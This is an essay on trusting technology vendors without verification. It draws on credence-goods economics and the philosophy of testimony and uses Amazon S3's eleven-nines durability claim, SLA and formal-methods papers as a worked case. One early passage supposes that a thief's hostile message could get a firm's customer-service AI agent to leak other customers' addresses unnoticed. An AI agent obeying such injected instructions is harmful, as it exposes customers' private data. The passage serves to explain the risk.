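# Trusting technology vendors without verification: reputation, track record and audit

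## Relying on technology you cannot inspect

Most people who use a complex technology rely on claims about its reliability and safety that they cannot check. They judge those claims by the maker's track record and reputation, and sometimes by an outside audit. Economists treat this as a problem of unequal information between buyers and sellers, while philosophers of testimony ask when it is reasonable to believe someone whose evidence one has not seen.

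Suppose a firm of forty people services heating boilers. It stores its only copy of its customer records (addresses, repair histories, payment details) with a large cloud company. It also lets an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text, read those records, answer customers' messages, book visits and issue small refunds. Nobody at the firm can inspect either system. The staff cannot walk through the data centres or read the code, and they could not interpret the AI developer's raw test results even if they received them. The firm would probably close if it lost the records, and if the agent went wrong, it might refund the wrong people or send one customer's address to another.

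Much larger customers are little better placed. In *Cloud Reassurance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2024) point out that some companies cut their own IT staff as they moved to the cloud, and that many customers may now lack the expertise to understand their risks. They cite a US Treasury report of February 2023, which found that many financial institutions, despite being tightly regulated, still struggled to obtain and digest information about cloud risks. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, told the researchers that these risks are exceptionally hard to assess. Customers do still decide how many data centres hold backup copies, and the boiler firm settled for one copy.

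A vendor is a company that supplies a technology and makes claims about it, so the firm has two. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as that the store will not lose files, or that the agent will ignore instructions hidden in a customer's message. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the vendor's word, so even a close reading of the vendor's own technical paper does not count. A track record is the observed history of a product's successes and failures. A reputation is what others believe about the vendor, and the vendor can lose a good one by failing them. An audit is a structured examination by a party outside the vendor that ends in a stated conclusion.

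A vendor's reputation can differ from its track record. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) makes the same distinction for people in *Experts*, where he calls someone a reputational expert if many people believe him to be an expert, whether or not he is one.

### What a buyer can find out

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006)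 describes how a car owner who has paid for a repair may still worry that the mechanic never did the work, or did work the car did not need, because a car that runs afterward might have run without the repair.

Most products mix the three, so it is more useful to classify their qualities than the products. The price of cloud storage is a search quality. Its speed is an experience quality, and its availability, the share of time customers can reach the service, is more or less one too. A few months of use will give the firm a fair idea of both. Durability, the probability that a stored object still exists and is intact after a year, is a credence quality. Amazon gives a figure of 99.999999999 per cent (eleven nines) for its S3 storage service, which is so close to certainty that a customer whose files all survive learns almost nothing about whether it is right. A customer who loses a file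 does learn something, but too late, and perhaps years after the loss if nobody had reason to open the file.

Similarly, the firm knows within a week whether the agent writes politely and books the right day, but it cannot judge the agent's safeguards so easily. It sees how the agent handles the messages that customers happen to send, but not how it would handle one that a thief wrote to extract other people's addresses. If such a message has already worked, the leak may have left no trace in anything the staff read. With both systems, the firm knows what it needs but has the first of the car owner's two worries, that it may be paying for something it does not get.

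How a quality is classified also depends on the buyer. A laboratory that can send the agent ten thousand hostile messages will learn through testing some of what the boiler firm has to take on trust.

Credence qualities also cause problems for reputation. Darby (1975), in *Qualitative Information, Reputation, and Monopolistic Competition*, held that reputation always rests on past performance, and in his account of branded goods, buyers can tell after the sale whether they got the quality that justified a higher price. Buyers of durable storage mostly cannot tell whether it is durable, but they can tell one another about speed, price and support staff. A storage company may therefore owe its good name to qualities other than durability, the one whose failure would close the firm.

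### Believing what only others have evidence for

If the philosopher John Hardwig is right, a firm can have good reason to believe what it cannot check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with things he believes without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

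Hardwig's argument concerns two people, A and B, and a proposition, p. A has evidence for p, meaning roughly anything that counts toward establishing that p is true. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig concludes that B then has good reasons to believe p as well. In the firm's case, A is an engineer at the storage company, B is the firm's owner, and p might be that the store keeps every file on several machines in separate buildings.

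B's reasons for believing p are odd because they are about A. They support the view that A has carried out the inquiry that p calls for. In Hardwig's view, the case for p is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before. A chain of people who vouch for one another is therefore sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe an expert without having made the inquiry, being able to make it, or being able to assess or even understand the expert's evidence. His main reason is that otherwise a very large share of what people believe in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which some fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years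 collecting data. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig defends this kind of belief against the objection that it is blind, since a person who suspends his own judgement seems to have no way of telling information from misinformation. He calls Kant's maxim, to think for oneself, a romantic ideal. Someone who followed it in everything would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" and therefore less rational beliefs. The owner of the boiler firm could read about disk failures for a year and still be a worse judge of the store than the people who run it.

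In a later paper (1991), Hardwig accepted the word "blind". Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, reconstructs his reasoning as a choice among four unwelcome options: people can know things while blind to the reasons for them; there is no knowledge in fields with too much evidence for one mind; people can know things only by ignoring most of the best evidence; or knowledge belongs to groups and not to individuals. Hardwig finds the second and third implausible, leaves the fourth aside, and accepts the first.

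Goldman thinks that this concedes too much, since blind reliance hardly sounds justified. He imagines a driver sitting in a parked car with his eyes shut while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver may reasonably believe what he hears, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. That fact about the speaker is enough to remove the driver's justification, and laypeople can often learn such facts about the people they rely on. Goldman goes on to classify the kinds that a novice can use.

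Others, including *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, reject the premise that B has no evidence for p. Hardwig anticipated this objection. He says that if another expert, C, has evidence against p, only A's evidence counts against C's, and B's reasons for believing A do not. For a buyer's purposes, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. If engineers assert such things more often when they are true than when they are false, hearing an engineer assert p makes p more probable. Hardwig thinks the word "evidence" matters little as long as one grants that B's reasons depend on A's, and he is surely right about that.

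Kappel adds that Hardwig's formula does not involve trust, since an owner with good reasons to think that the engineers have done their work is drawing a conclusion from those reasons. Often the owner has no such reasons and merely lacks any sign to the contrary. Kappel proposes that the owner then relies on trust, a disposition to believe a source without working through an inference. He argues that this disposition can yield knowledge if it discriminates between sources and gives way when contrary signs appear, at least for those who accept that beliefs are justified by being formed in reliable ways. On this view, the firm might take a vendor's word without first gathering evidence of its reliability, provided that it would stop on learning that the vendor had once concealed a loss of data.

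Hardwig allows an exception: a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or will not admit a mistake. These suspicions matter more for laypeople than for the expert's colleagues, who can test a biased argument and expose the bias. A vendor speaking about its own product always has a stake in the answer, so Hardwig's argument does not apply as it stands to the vendor's claims. It applies better where someone without that stake has examined the product, or where rivals and outside engineers are able to expose a false claim.

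He also considers asking a second expert about the first, which is roughly what a firm does when it reads an auditor's report. In his view, this extends and refines one's reliance on experts without ending it. The firm now depends on the auditor as well. Deferring to anyone also presupposes that sustained inquiry can settle the question. Even an AI model's developer may be unable to settle how it will behave in circumstances that nobody has tried, in which case nobody the firm relies on knows the answer.

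### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives chairs and the weather as examples. People depend on both and can be harmed by both, yet many philosophers would deny that anyone trusts a chair. The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to Annette Baier. Her 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* starts from the need to leave things in other people's care. She cannot always guard her stamp collection, so she must sometimes leave it with others, presumably people she trusts. On her account, trust adds to reliance the expectation that the other person will take care of the thing out of goodwill, rather than out of fear, grudgingly or by accident.

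The difference shows when things go wrong. Baier wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes later philosophers for ignoring the possibility of being let down and treating every breach of trust as a betrayal. All three terms can apply to the boiler firm. If a disk fails in the ordinary way, the firm is disappointed. If an engineer at the storage company carelessly deletes a backup, the company has let the firm down. If the company knew of a fault and went on selling the service as sound, "betrayed" seems the right word.

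A vendor's motives matter most where its work is hardest to check, unless an outsider does the checking. When customers can judge a quality before buying (a search quality) or through use (an experience quality), they can rely on the vendor with little concern for its motives. Customers usually cannot judge a credence quality even after using the product, and a vendor that performs out of fear of being caught will perform only where somebody might catch it.

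Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a quality of whoever is trusted, and either can exist without the other. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people cannot overcome a crisis of trust by rushing to trust more. She also expected little from openness alone, which removes secrecy but may not reduce deception. O'Neill (2011) adds in *Perverting Trust* that general attitudes of trust and mistrust are seldom much use to someone making a decision, who has to judge whether others mean what they say, and will do it, in a specific matter. "Do we trust the storage company?" is a poor question for the boiler firm because the company might be excellent at keeping files but evasive about prices. Evidence could help the firm judge whether the company keeps enough separate copies of these records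 and will still be doing so next year.

### Persons and systems

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust, such as trust in a friend, is a general confidence in the person more than in any particular act. Social trust is confidence that strangers will behave reliably and predictably, and it doesn't require knowing them or their motives. Morals and reputation sustain interpersonal trust, while laws and security technologies sustain social trust by constraining what people do. One can ask a friend to carry a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the second arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery service.

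Schneier argues that people constantly confuse the two kinds of trust because they use one word for both. They do this above all with companies, thinking of them as friends when they are services, and companies profit from the mistake. In his view, corporations "are precisely as immoral as they can get away with". He expects AI to make the confusion worse, partly because people will converse with these systems in ordinary language and ascribe human qualities to them. When the boiler firm's agent books the wrong day and apologises gracefully, the apology is no evidence about its safeguards, though it may well feel like evidence. Schneier also separates trusting a company from having no choice but to entrust oneself to it. This distinction has some relevance to cloud storage, since Pendleton and colleagues found that the three largest providers held about two-thirds of the market for cloud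 infrastructure and platforms in 2023.

His remedy is government. Health and safety codes let people eat in a restaurant without worrying about the kitchen, and he does not believe that markets will produce the equivalent for AI on their own. Readers can accept his warning about friendship without sharing his opinion of corporations. It is harder to accept his treatment of reputation as a matter of human connection, because his own example of social trust is the Uber ride, in which driver and passenger are strangers who behave well partly because they are competing for star ratings. A star rating is a reputation that a company maintains by machine for millions of people who will never meet. A cloud vendor can similarly have reason to behave well because it does not want to lose its good name, with no friendship involved. The strength of that incentive depends on whether customers would ever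 learn that the vendor had failed them.

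## Establishing what the vendor has promised

A customer can tell that a vendor has failed only if they know what the vendor promised. Suppose the boiler firm stores its data with Amazon, and the owner has read about the eleven nines of durability. Before deciding whether to believe the figure, the owner needs to know what Amazon is counting, over what period, and which causes of loss it has allowed for.

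The owner also needs to know whether the figure is a design target, a measured result or a contractual promise. A design target is what engineers build a system to meet. A measured result counts what has happened to real files. A contractual promise means that the vendor owes something if it falls short of the figure. A vendor can honestly state a design target without having measured whether its system meets it, and can meet a target for years without promising it to anybody.

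Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, usually words its durability claim for S3 as a target. *Amazon S3 FAQs* describes S3 as "designed to provide" eleven nines of durability. AWS is less careful in *Amazon S3 Storage Classes*, which compares the versions of the service sold at different prices. It describes S3 as "designed to exceed" the figure and objects in one archive version as "protected by" it, a phrase that implies the figure has already been established.

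### One object in ten million years

Amazon first published the figure in May 2010, having previously described S3 only as "highly durable". The AWS announcement, *New: Amazon S3 Reduced Redundancy Storage*, defined durability as a yearly probability for each object (roughly, a file), so the chance of losing any one object in a year is 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. A customer with 10,000 objects can expect 10,000 × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁻⁷ losses a year, or one every 10 million years on average. Amazon gave the same example and calculated it correctly.

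Other companies have made arithmetic errors when explaining the figure to customers. Backblaze, a rival storage company that also claims eleven nines, says that customers who store a million objects for 10 million years should expect to lose one. That is 10¹³ object-years, so the expected number of losses is 100. Losing only one would take thirteen nines. Wasabi, another storage company, puts its average file at about 800 megabytes and says that a petabyte (a million gigabytes) holds about 1.2 billion of them, but at that size it would hold about 1.25 million. Neither error endangers a file, but they suggest that few people use the figure to calculate anything.

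An average also doesn't show whether losses happen separately or all at once. The firm with 10,000 objects would have the same average if it lost one object every 10 million years or all 10,000 together once every 100 billion years. These are very different risks for a firm that can survive losing an invoice but not its customer list.

Amazon can test the durability target better than any customer can, because it stores far more objects. In *Expanding the Cloud* (2010), a post on his blog All Things Distributed, Amazon's chief technology officer Werner Vogels wrote that S3 already held over 100 billion objects. At the claimed rate, the whole service would then have lost about one object a year. If Amazon published the number of objects its engineers actually find missing, customers could compare the target with a measured result. The durability section of its FAQs gives no such count.

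### Which losses the figure covers

Amazon's 2010 definition of durability counted any loss of an object within the year, whatever the cause. Amazon added that customers could stop worrying about backups, fires, theft, meteor strikes, earthquakes and toddlers. *Cloudy Snake Oil* (2014), by the bookmarking service Pinboard, called the claim "utterly dishonest" because it implied a chance of less than one in 100 billion that Amazon would abruptly go out of business. Pinboard was right about the claim as Amazon had defined it, but the charge of dishonesty is harder to sustain if the claim covered only failing disks, which seems to be what the engineers had in mind. In its current FAQs, AWS describes the durability design as a function of how often storage devices fail and how quickly S3 can detect a failure and copy the data again.

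AWS's treatment of buildings is further evidence for the narrow reading. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones, which have separate power and cooling and are many kilometres apart, though within 100 kilometres of one another. Standard S3 storage spreads each object across at least three zones. A cheaper version, One Zone, keeps everything in a single zone, and AWS warns that a fire or water damage there could destroy the data. Yet AWS states eleven nines for both. The One Zone figure excludes the destruction of the zone, as AWS acknowledges in its FAQs. It is less clear whether the standard figure allows for several zones failing together.

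The figure doesn't cover deletion either. When someone uses a customer's account to delete an object, S3 deletes it at once and AWS cannot recover it, even if that person was a careless employee or a thief with an employee's password. AWS offers protections, such as keeping old versions of every object, but customers have to turn them on. A firm of forty people is probably much more likely to lose its customer records through a mistaken deletion than through disk failures.

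AWS has also changed how it describes the disasters that S3 is designed to survive. *Announcing Amazon S3 Reduced Redundancy Storage* (2010) said that standard storage was designed to "sustain the concurrent loss of data in two facilities", and Pinboard found the same words in the FAQs four years later. The current user guide, *Data protection in Amazon S3*, says that it is designed to survive the loss of one entire availability zone. A zone can contain several data centres, so losing one may be a larger disaster than losing two facilities. But the new wording does not clearly cover the loss of two facilities in different zones, which the old wording did. Customers who worry about that case should ask AWS about it, and the data losses in the Gulf in 2026 make the worry reasonable.

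### How a vendor calculates eleven nines

Five days after Amazon's announcement, a commentary in Cloud Security Alliance's *Amazon AWS* (2010) asked exactly how the company had arrived at the number. AWS's FAQs list the inputs to the calculation but not their values. Backblaze has published its full calculation for its own service, so readers can at least see how this kind of figure is calculated.

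Backblaze splits each file into 20 pieces, called shards, and puts them on 20 different drives. It uses erasure coding, which adds redundant data so that any 17 shards are enough to reconstruct the file. When a drive fails, Backblaze rebuilds its contents from the others. The file is lost only if four of the 20 drives fail before the first has been rebuilt.

The calculation uses the drive failure rate and the average rebuild time, and Backblaze adjusts both. Its drives had failed at an annual rate of 0.81 per cent over the previous 60 days. Backblaze halves this to 0.41 per cent because it estimates that a data recovery company could recover everything from half of the failed drives. It assumes that a rebuild takes 6.5 days on average, including a day before work begins.

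From these figures, the expected number of failures among the 20 drives in any period of 6.5 days is

λ = 20 × 0.0041 × 6.5/365 ≈ 0.00146.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of a particular number of events in a fixed period if they happen independently and at a constant rate. For four failures, it gives

e^(−λ) × λ⁴/4! ≈ 1.89 × 10⁻¹³.

A year contains about 56 such periods, so the yearly probability of losing a file is about 1.06 × 10⁻¹¹. That is slightly worse than one in 100 billion, so Backblaze gets its eleventh nine by rounding. Its alternative method uses the binomial distribution, which counts the ways four of 20 drives can fail. With the same inputs, it gives about 7.7 × 10⁻¹², which is eleven nines without rounding.

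Small changes to the inputs matter much more than the choice of method. Because a loss takes four drive failures, its yearly probability rises with the fourth power of the drive failure rate and the cube of the rebuild time. Without the allowance for rescued drives, the result is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or nine nines. Backblaze's rule of thumb is a day of rebuilding per terabyte, which with the day's delay makes 13 days for a 12-terabyte drive. Using that rebuild time, again without the allowance, gives eight nines. Backblaze had earlier published eight nines, and attributes the improvement to lower failure rates and faster drive replacement.

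The most important assumption is independence. The calculation can multiply small probabilities into a minute one only if one drive's failure does not make another's more likely. But drives can share a manufacturing defect, a power supply, a building or a faulty software update, and any of these can cause a correlated failure, in which several drives fail together and the redundancy is useless. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that destroys four of a file's 20 drives before anybody can rebuild them, the annual probability of losing the file is at least one in a million. That is about 100,000 times the calculated figure, and improving the drives will not reduce it.

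Backblaze itself makes much the same point, and says in its title that the result doesn't matter. It thinks the calculation stops being of practical use at around the eighth nine, because a war, a flood or a billing problem is far more likely to destroy the data than drive failure. Its billing example is the most useful for a small firm. A customer changes credit cards, the warning emails go to the spam folder, and nobody answers the vendor's calls because they come from an unfamiliar number. Eventually the vendor deletes the data to make room for a paying customer. Backblaze guesses that the chance of this is greater than one in a million. If so, a customer who pays by card has at best six nines of durability, however reliable the drives are.

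Cloudflare, Akamai and other storage companies also state eleven nines. The figure can still help distinguish a service built to survive several failures from one built to survive fewer. In 2010 Amazon introduced a cheaper version of S3 with four nines, at which a customer with 10,000 objects would lose about one a year, which the customer might notice. But when vendors all state eleven nines, a customer cannot tell from the figure which is safest, particularly as Backblaze reports that the industry has no agreed way to calculate it. The boiler firm would learn more by asking how many separate sites hold its records, whether it can recover from a mistaken deletion, and what happens if a payment fails.

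### What Amazon owes if data disappears

A service level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract that sets out what a provider owes if service falls below a stated level. AWS's *Amazon S3 Service Level Agreement*, last updated in November 2023, covers only availability and never uses the word "durability". AWS promises to use commercially reasonable efforts to meet a monthly uptime percentage. If it misses, the customer can claim a credit worth a share of that month's charges for the affected storage. The table below gives the terms for standard storage. Its downtime column assumes a 30-day month in which the customer sends requests continuously and all of them fail during the outage.

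| Monthly uptime | Equivalent downtime | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | up to 43 minutes | none |
| 99.0% to just under 99.9% | 43 minutes to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | 7.2 to 36 hours | 25% |
| under 95.0% | more than 36 hours | 100% |

A vendor's design target can be much stricter than its contractual promise. AWS designs standard S3 storage for 99.99 per cent availability but compensates customers only if uptime drops below 99.9 per cent, so the contract allows ten times as much downtime as the design. AWS also has a durability target for S3, but makes no corresponding promise.

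Even the availability promise is narrower than it looks. For each five-minute interval, AWS calculates the share of a customer's requests that failed with an internal error. Monthly uptime is 100 per cent minus the average of these error rates. An interval with no requests counts as error-free, so an overnight outage while the firm's systems are idle does not lower the uptime figure. If every request fails for three hours one morning, 36 of the month's 8,640 intervals are bad and uptime is 99.58 per cent. On a monthly bill of $50, the firm could claim $5 off a future bill if it applied in time and sent logs of the failed requests. AWS does not issue credits of a dollar or less.

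A lost file might not affect this calculation. In 2010 Amazon announced that S3 would return the error "Method Not Allowed" when asked for an object it had detected was lost. The SLA counts only the errors "InternalError" and "ServiceUnavailable". If S3 still responds this way, AWS could permanently lose the boiler firm's customer list and record 100% uptime for that month.

The remaining terms are in AWS's general customer agreement, last updated in June 2026. AWS promises to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content against loss. This is the closest it comes to a contractual promise of durability, but it commits AWS only to making an effort. The same agreement makes customers responsible for backing up their content, which Amazon's announcement had told them not to worry about. AWS gives no warranty that content will not be lost and accepts no liability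 for its value. It caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the service in the preceding 12 months, and excludes liability for failures beyond its reasonable control, including those caused by earthquakes, power outages and war.

The agreement also supersedes any earlier representations about its subject, so a customer would struggle to rely on the 2010 blog post as a term of the contract. Some local laws override these limits, and for customers in the European Union, AWS does not exclude liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Large customers may also be able to negotiate their own terms, but the boiler firm almost certainly cannot.

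If the eleven nines covered every cause of loss, AWS could promise a million dollars for each lost object at an average cost of ten cents a year for a customer with 10,000 objects. Its refusal to do so does not show that its engineers doubt the calculation, because customers might delete their own files and claim for them, and a single disaster could bring thousands of genuine claims at once. But the calculation assumes independent failures, so it does not account for such a disaster. The contract is therefore consistent with the narrow reading of the claim, as a target for surviving broken disks.

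### What Amazon has published about its methods

Amazon has published more about how it keeps its software from losing data than about how it calculates the nines in its durability figure. What it has published is mainly about formal methods, mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system should do and checking whether it does. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes the use of TLA+, a language in which engineers write a precise description of a design. They may require, for example, that the system never loses or corrupts data it has accepted. They also describe what might go wrong around the system, such as disk errors, crashes, data-centre failures and operator mistakes. A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of events in the described system for one that breaks the requirement.

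The best evidence that model checking catches real faults comes from DynamoDB, an Amazon database. Its designer had tested the code heavily and written informal proofs that the design was correct. The model checker still found a bug that could lose data, after a sequence of failures and recoveries at least 35 steps long. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. Newcombe and colleagues argue that such bugs can't be dismissed as improbable, because people are poor at estimating how often rare combinations occur in a system handling millions of requests a second. That is a good reason to use model checking, and to be cautious about any durability figure that rests on someone's estimate of rare combinations.

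A correct design can still have faulty code. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers checked for such faults in ShardStore, the software of more than 40,000 lines that Amazon was then introducing on the machines that hold S3's data. For each component, they wrote a much simpler program, called a reference model, that shows what the component should do. The model of an elaborate index on disk, for example, was a simple lookup table. Automated tests ran random sequences of operations on both the component and its model, and checked that the results agreed and that the component lost or changed data only where the model allowed it. Other tests introduced crashes or ran several operations at once. The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching customers, including some that ordinary testing had missed.

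Bornholt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attempt full formal verification, a proof that the software is correct, which they considered impractical for a system of that size and complexity. They also did not check what happens if the system crashes while several operations are running at once, because they had found no effective automated way to do it. Bornholt's co-authors include researchers from three universities, but most of them worked for Amazon, and the boiler firm has no evidence from outside Amazon that the checks ran as described.

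Even if accepted in full, the two papers only partly support the eleven nines. They make it more believable that S3's software will not lose files through its own errors, which matters because one bug could damage every copy of an object, but they do not give a rate of loss. Bornholt and colleagues tested the software on individual storage machines, and they note that S3 relies on copying data across several machines for durability, so that a crash on one does not lose anything. The eleven nines therefore depend on how likely those machines are to fail together, which neither paper estimates.

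## Weighing the vendor's own word

Most of what the boiler firm can learn about S3 comes from Amazon, including the eleven nines, the three zones and the research papers. Hardwig allowed laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert with a stake in the answer, and Amazon's stake is large. But ignoring everything Amazon publishes about S3 would make sense only if an interested party's statement were no evidence at all. Philosophers disagree even about when a hearer may believe a stranger with nothing to gain.

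### Two views of testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in or out of court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the main dispute as being over what a hearer needs before believing it. Reductionists, following David Hume, require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think a hearer may believe a speaker by default and needs reasons only to doubt.

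In *Testimony*, Gelfert (2018) quotes Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from what others report. Hume thought experience justified believing reports, because they had usually turned out true. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that nobody has personally checked enough reports to know this. Most people have confirmed very little medicine or history for themselves, and if they check one speaker by asking another, they then have to check the second.

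In *Against Gullibility* (1994), the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker concedes that point and defends a more modest requirement. A hearer has to show only that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, not that people in general tell the truth. To be trustworthy, the speaker must be sincere and competent, where competent means that if she sincerely made the statement, it would be true. The hearer may presume sincerity while watching for signs of deceit, but may presume competence only on everyday matters, such as the speaker's name or what she ate for breakfast. On subjects that people often get wrong, the hearer needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

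Reid compared believing people to believing one's senses. He thought humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to sense when not to believe them. Tyler Burge proposed a modern version in 1993, the Acceptance Principle, under which a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Fricker calls a general presumption in favour of speakers "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

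Each side has an example that the other has trouble explaining. A traveller in a strange country asks a passer-by the way to her hotel, who says it is three blocks down the road. She seems entitled to believe this, although she has very little of the evidence that a reductionist asks for. A reader who believes an anonymous blogger on a website he has never seen before seems gullible, although he has no particular reason for doubt.

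### Whether the default survives a motive

Amazon's sales page differs from both examples because the owner knows that the claims come from Amazon and that Amazon wants to make a sale. It is closer to the traveller asking a taxi driver, who would like the fare, whether the hotel is within walking distance.

On Fricker's view, the owner may not presume that Amazon is competent, since eleven nines of durability is not an everyday matter like what someone ate for breakfast. The owner would need specific knowledge of Amazon's engineers, and most of that comes from Amazon. A strict reductionist, who excludes reasons that rest on testimony, would leave the owner with little evidence beyond the staff's success in retrieving files. Even the presumption of sincerity is doubtful here. Fricker derives it from the fact that nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere, and she says that it holds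 only as far as that fact does. That may be true of ordinary conversation but not of advertising.

Burge's principle is initially more favorable to Amazon but seems to lead to the same conclusion. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains that the entitlement to believe what others say presupposes normal conditions, in which what people present as true usually is true. It lasts until the hearer has reason to think that conditions are abnormal. Buyers who know that sellers often misrepresent their goods have such a reason.

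Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, defends trusting speakers by default. He argues that most are honest because lying makes people feel guilty, and because others resent liars and may refuse to help them. He compares a hearer to someone drawing blindfold from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones, who will usually get a red one without inspecting any. He accepts that deception sometimes benefits the speaker, and his analogy does not show how often people are honest when they are selling something. Customers cannot resent a vendor for a false durability figure if they never discover that it is false. Guilt may still restrain the people who write the vendor's claims, but if a claim passes from engineers to marketing staff to lawyers, perhaps none of them feels responsible for it.

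Herbert also gives the owner a reason not to rely on their impression of the sales page. Bond and DePaulo (2006), whom he cites, reviewed 384 research samples in which people judged whether others were lying. The judges' accuracy was within a few points of 50 per cent, about the same as chance. In a typical experiment they watched short videos of strangers, whereas a sales page doesn't even show the owner a face.

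The default of believing what people say therefore does not justify believing Amazon's page outright. Amazon has a motive to overstate the quality of its storage, so it might make the same statement whether or not it was true. That motive is not evidence that the statement is false, because a company with excellent storage has just as much reason to advertise it. A rule about when to believe people does not determine how much the motive should matter.

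### How far a claim should move belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Here the evidence is the vendor's statement. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

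Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance, or even odds, that S3 is as durable as Amazon says. If it is, Amazon would almost certainly say so, with a probability of 0.99. But rivals advertise the same figure, and the owner thinks Amazon would probably say so even if it were false, with a probability of 0.9. The statement is therefore 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 times as likely if it is true as if it is false. This moves the odds from 1 to 1.1 and the owner's belief from 50 per cent to 1.1/2.1, or about 52 per cent, so the statement is only weak evidence.

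If Amazon would make the claim only 10 per cent of the time when it was false, the ratio is 0.99/0.1 = 9.9, and belief rises to 9.9/10.9, or about 91 per cent. Amazon's statement is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the owner expects Amazon to behave differently if the claim is false. The owner's initial belief also matters. An owner who began at 10 per cent would end at about 11 per cent in the first case and 52 per cent in the second.

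With the first pair of probabilities, silence is much more informative than the claim. The vendor would state the figure with probability 0.99 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false, so it would stay silent with probability 0.01 if the figure were true and 0.1 if it were false. Silence would therefore cut the owner's belief from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. This gives every vendor a reason to state the figure, which is partly why stating it is such weak evidence.

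Research on cancer drugs offers some support for a probability as high as 0.9. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that both groups examined equally good drugs, that the nonprofit reports were all correct, and that the company reports never condemned a drug unfairly. Then 38 of every 100 company reports should have been unfavourable, but only five were. The other 33, or 87 per cent of the 38, avoided an unfavourable conclusion that the drug deserved. The true share may be lower, because companies may have sponsored reports on the more promising drugs. It may be higher for sales pages, which have to meet a lower standard than published research.

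### What makes a false claim less likely

A vendor can make a false claim by lying or by being wrong, and the owner's estimate has to include both. A motive to overstate can lead to either, because interests can also distort sincere opinions, as Goldman points out. An engineer who hopes for a figure of 99.999999999% may stop looking for mistakes once the calculation produces it.

Legal liability mainly discourages lying. Many countries prohibit misleading advertising, and a company with lawyers will hesitate to publish a plain falsehood. The effect depends on what a customer or regulator could prove, and on what the vendor would then owe. A claim that AWS designed a service "to provide" something is false only if its engineers didn't design it to do so, and AWS gives no warranty that content will not be lost. AWS risks a little more with its availability promise, because it would owe credits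 for missing the promised uptime. That gives it some reason not to promise more than it can deliver. Fear of losing business has a similar effect if customers would find out.

A specific claim gives more people the chance to catch an error. Nobody could have refuted Amazon's earlier phrase, "highly durable", but employees, contractors or former staff could contradict its statement that standard storage spreads each object across at least three zones. Even a precise claim can be impossible for customers to check. A customer with 10,000 objects will not live long enough to tell eleven nines of durability from nine, so outside Amazon the figure is close to a slogan. Amazon's engineers look after far more objects and might be able to test it.

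An admission against interest is a statement a vendor would prefer not to make. AWS is unlikely to have invented its warning about fires in One Zone storage, so the owner can believe it almost without reservation. But the warning also benefits AWS, because it steers cautious customers toward more expensive storage and gives AWS a defence against those who ignore it. A vendor may also admit a small weakness to make its next claim more believable. The warning is good evidence about fires in One Zone but adds little support to AWS's claim of eleven nines of durability.

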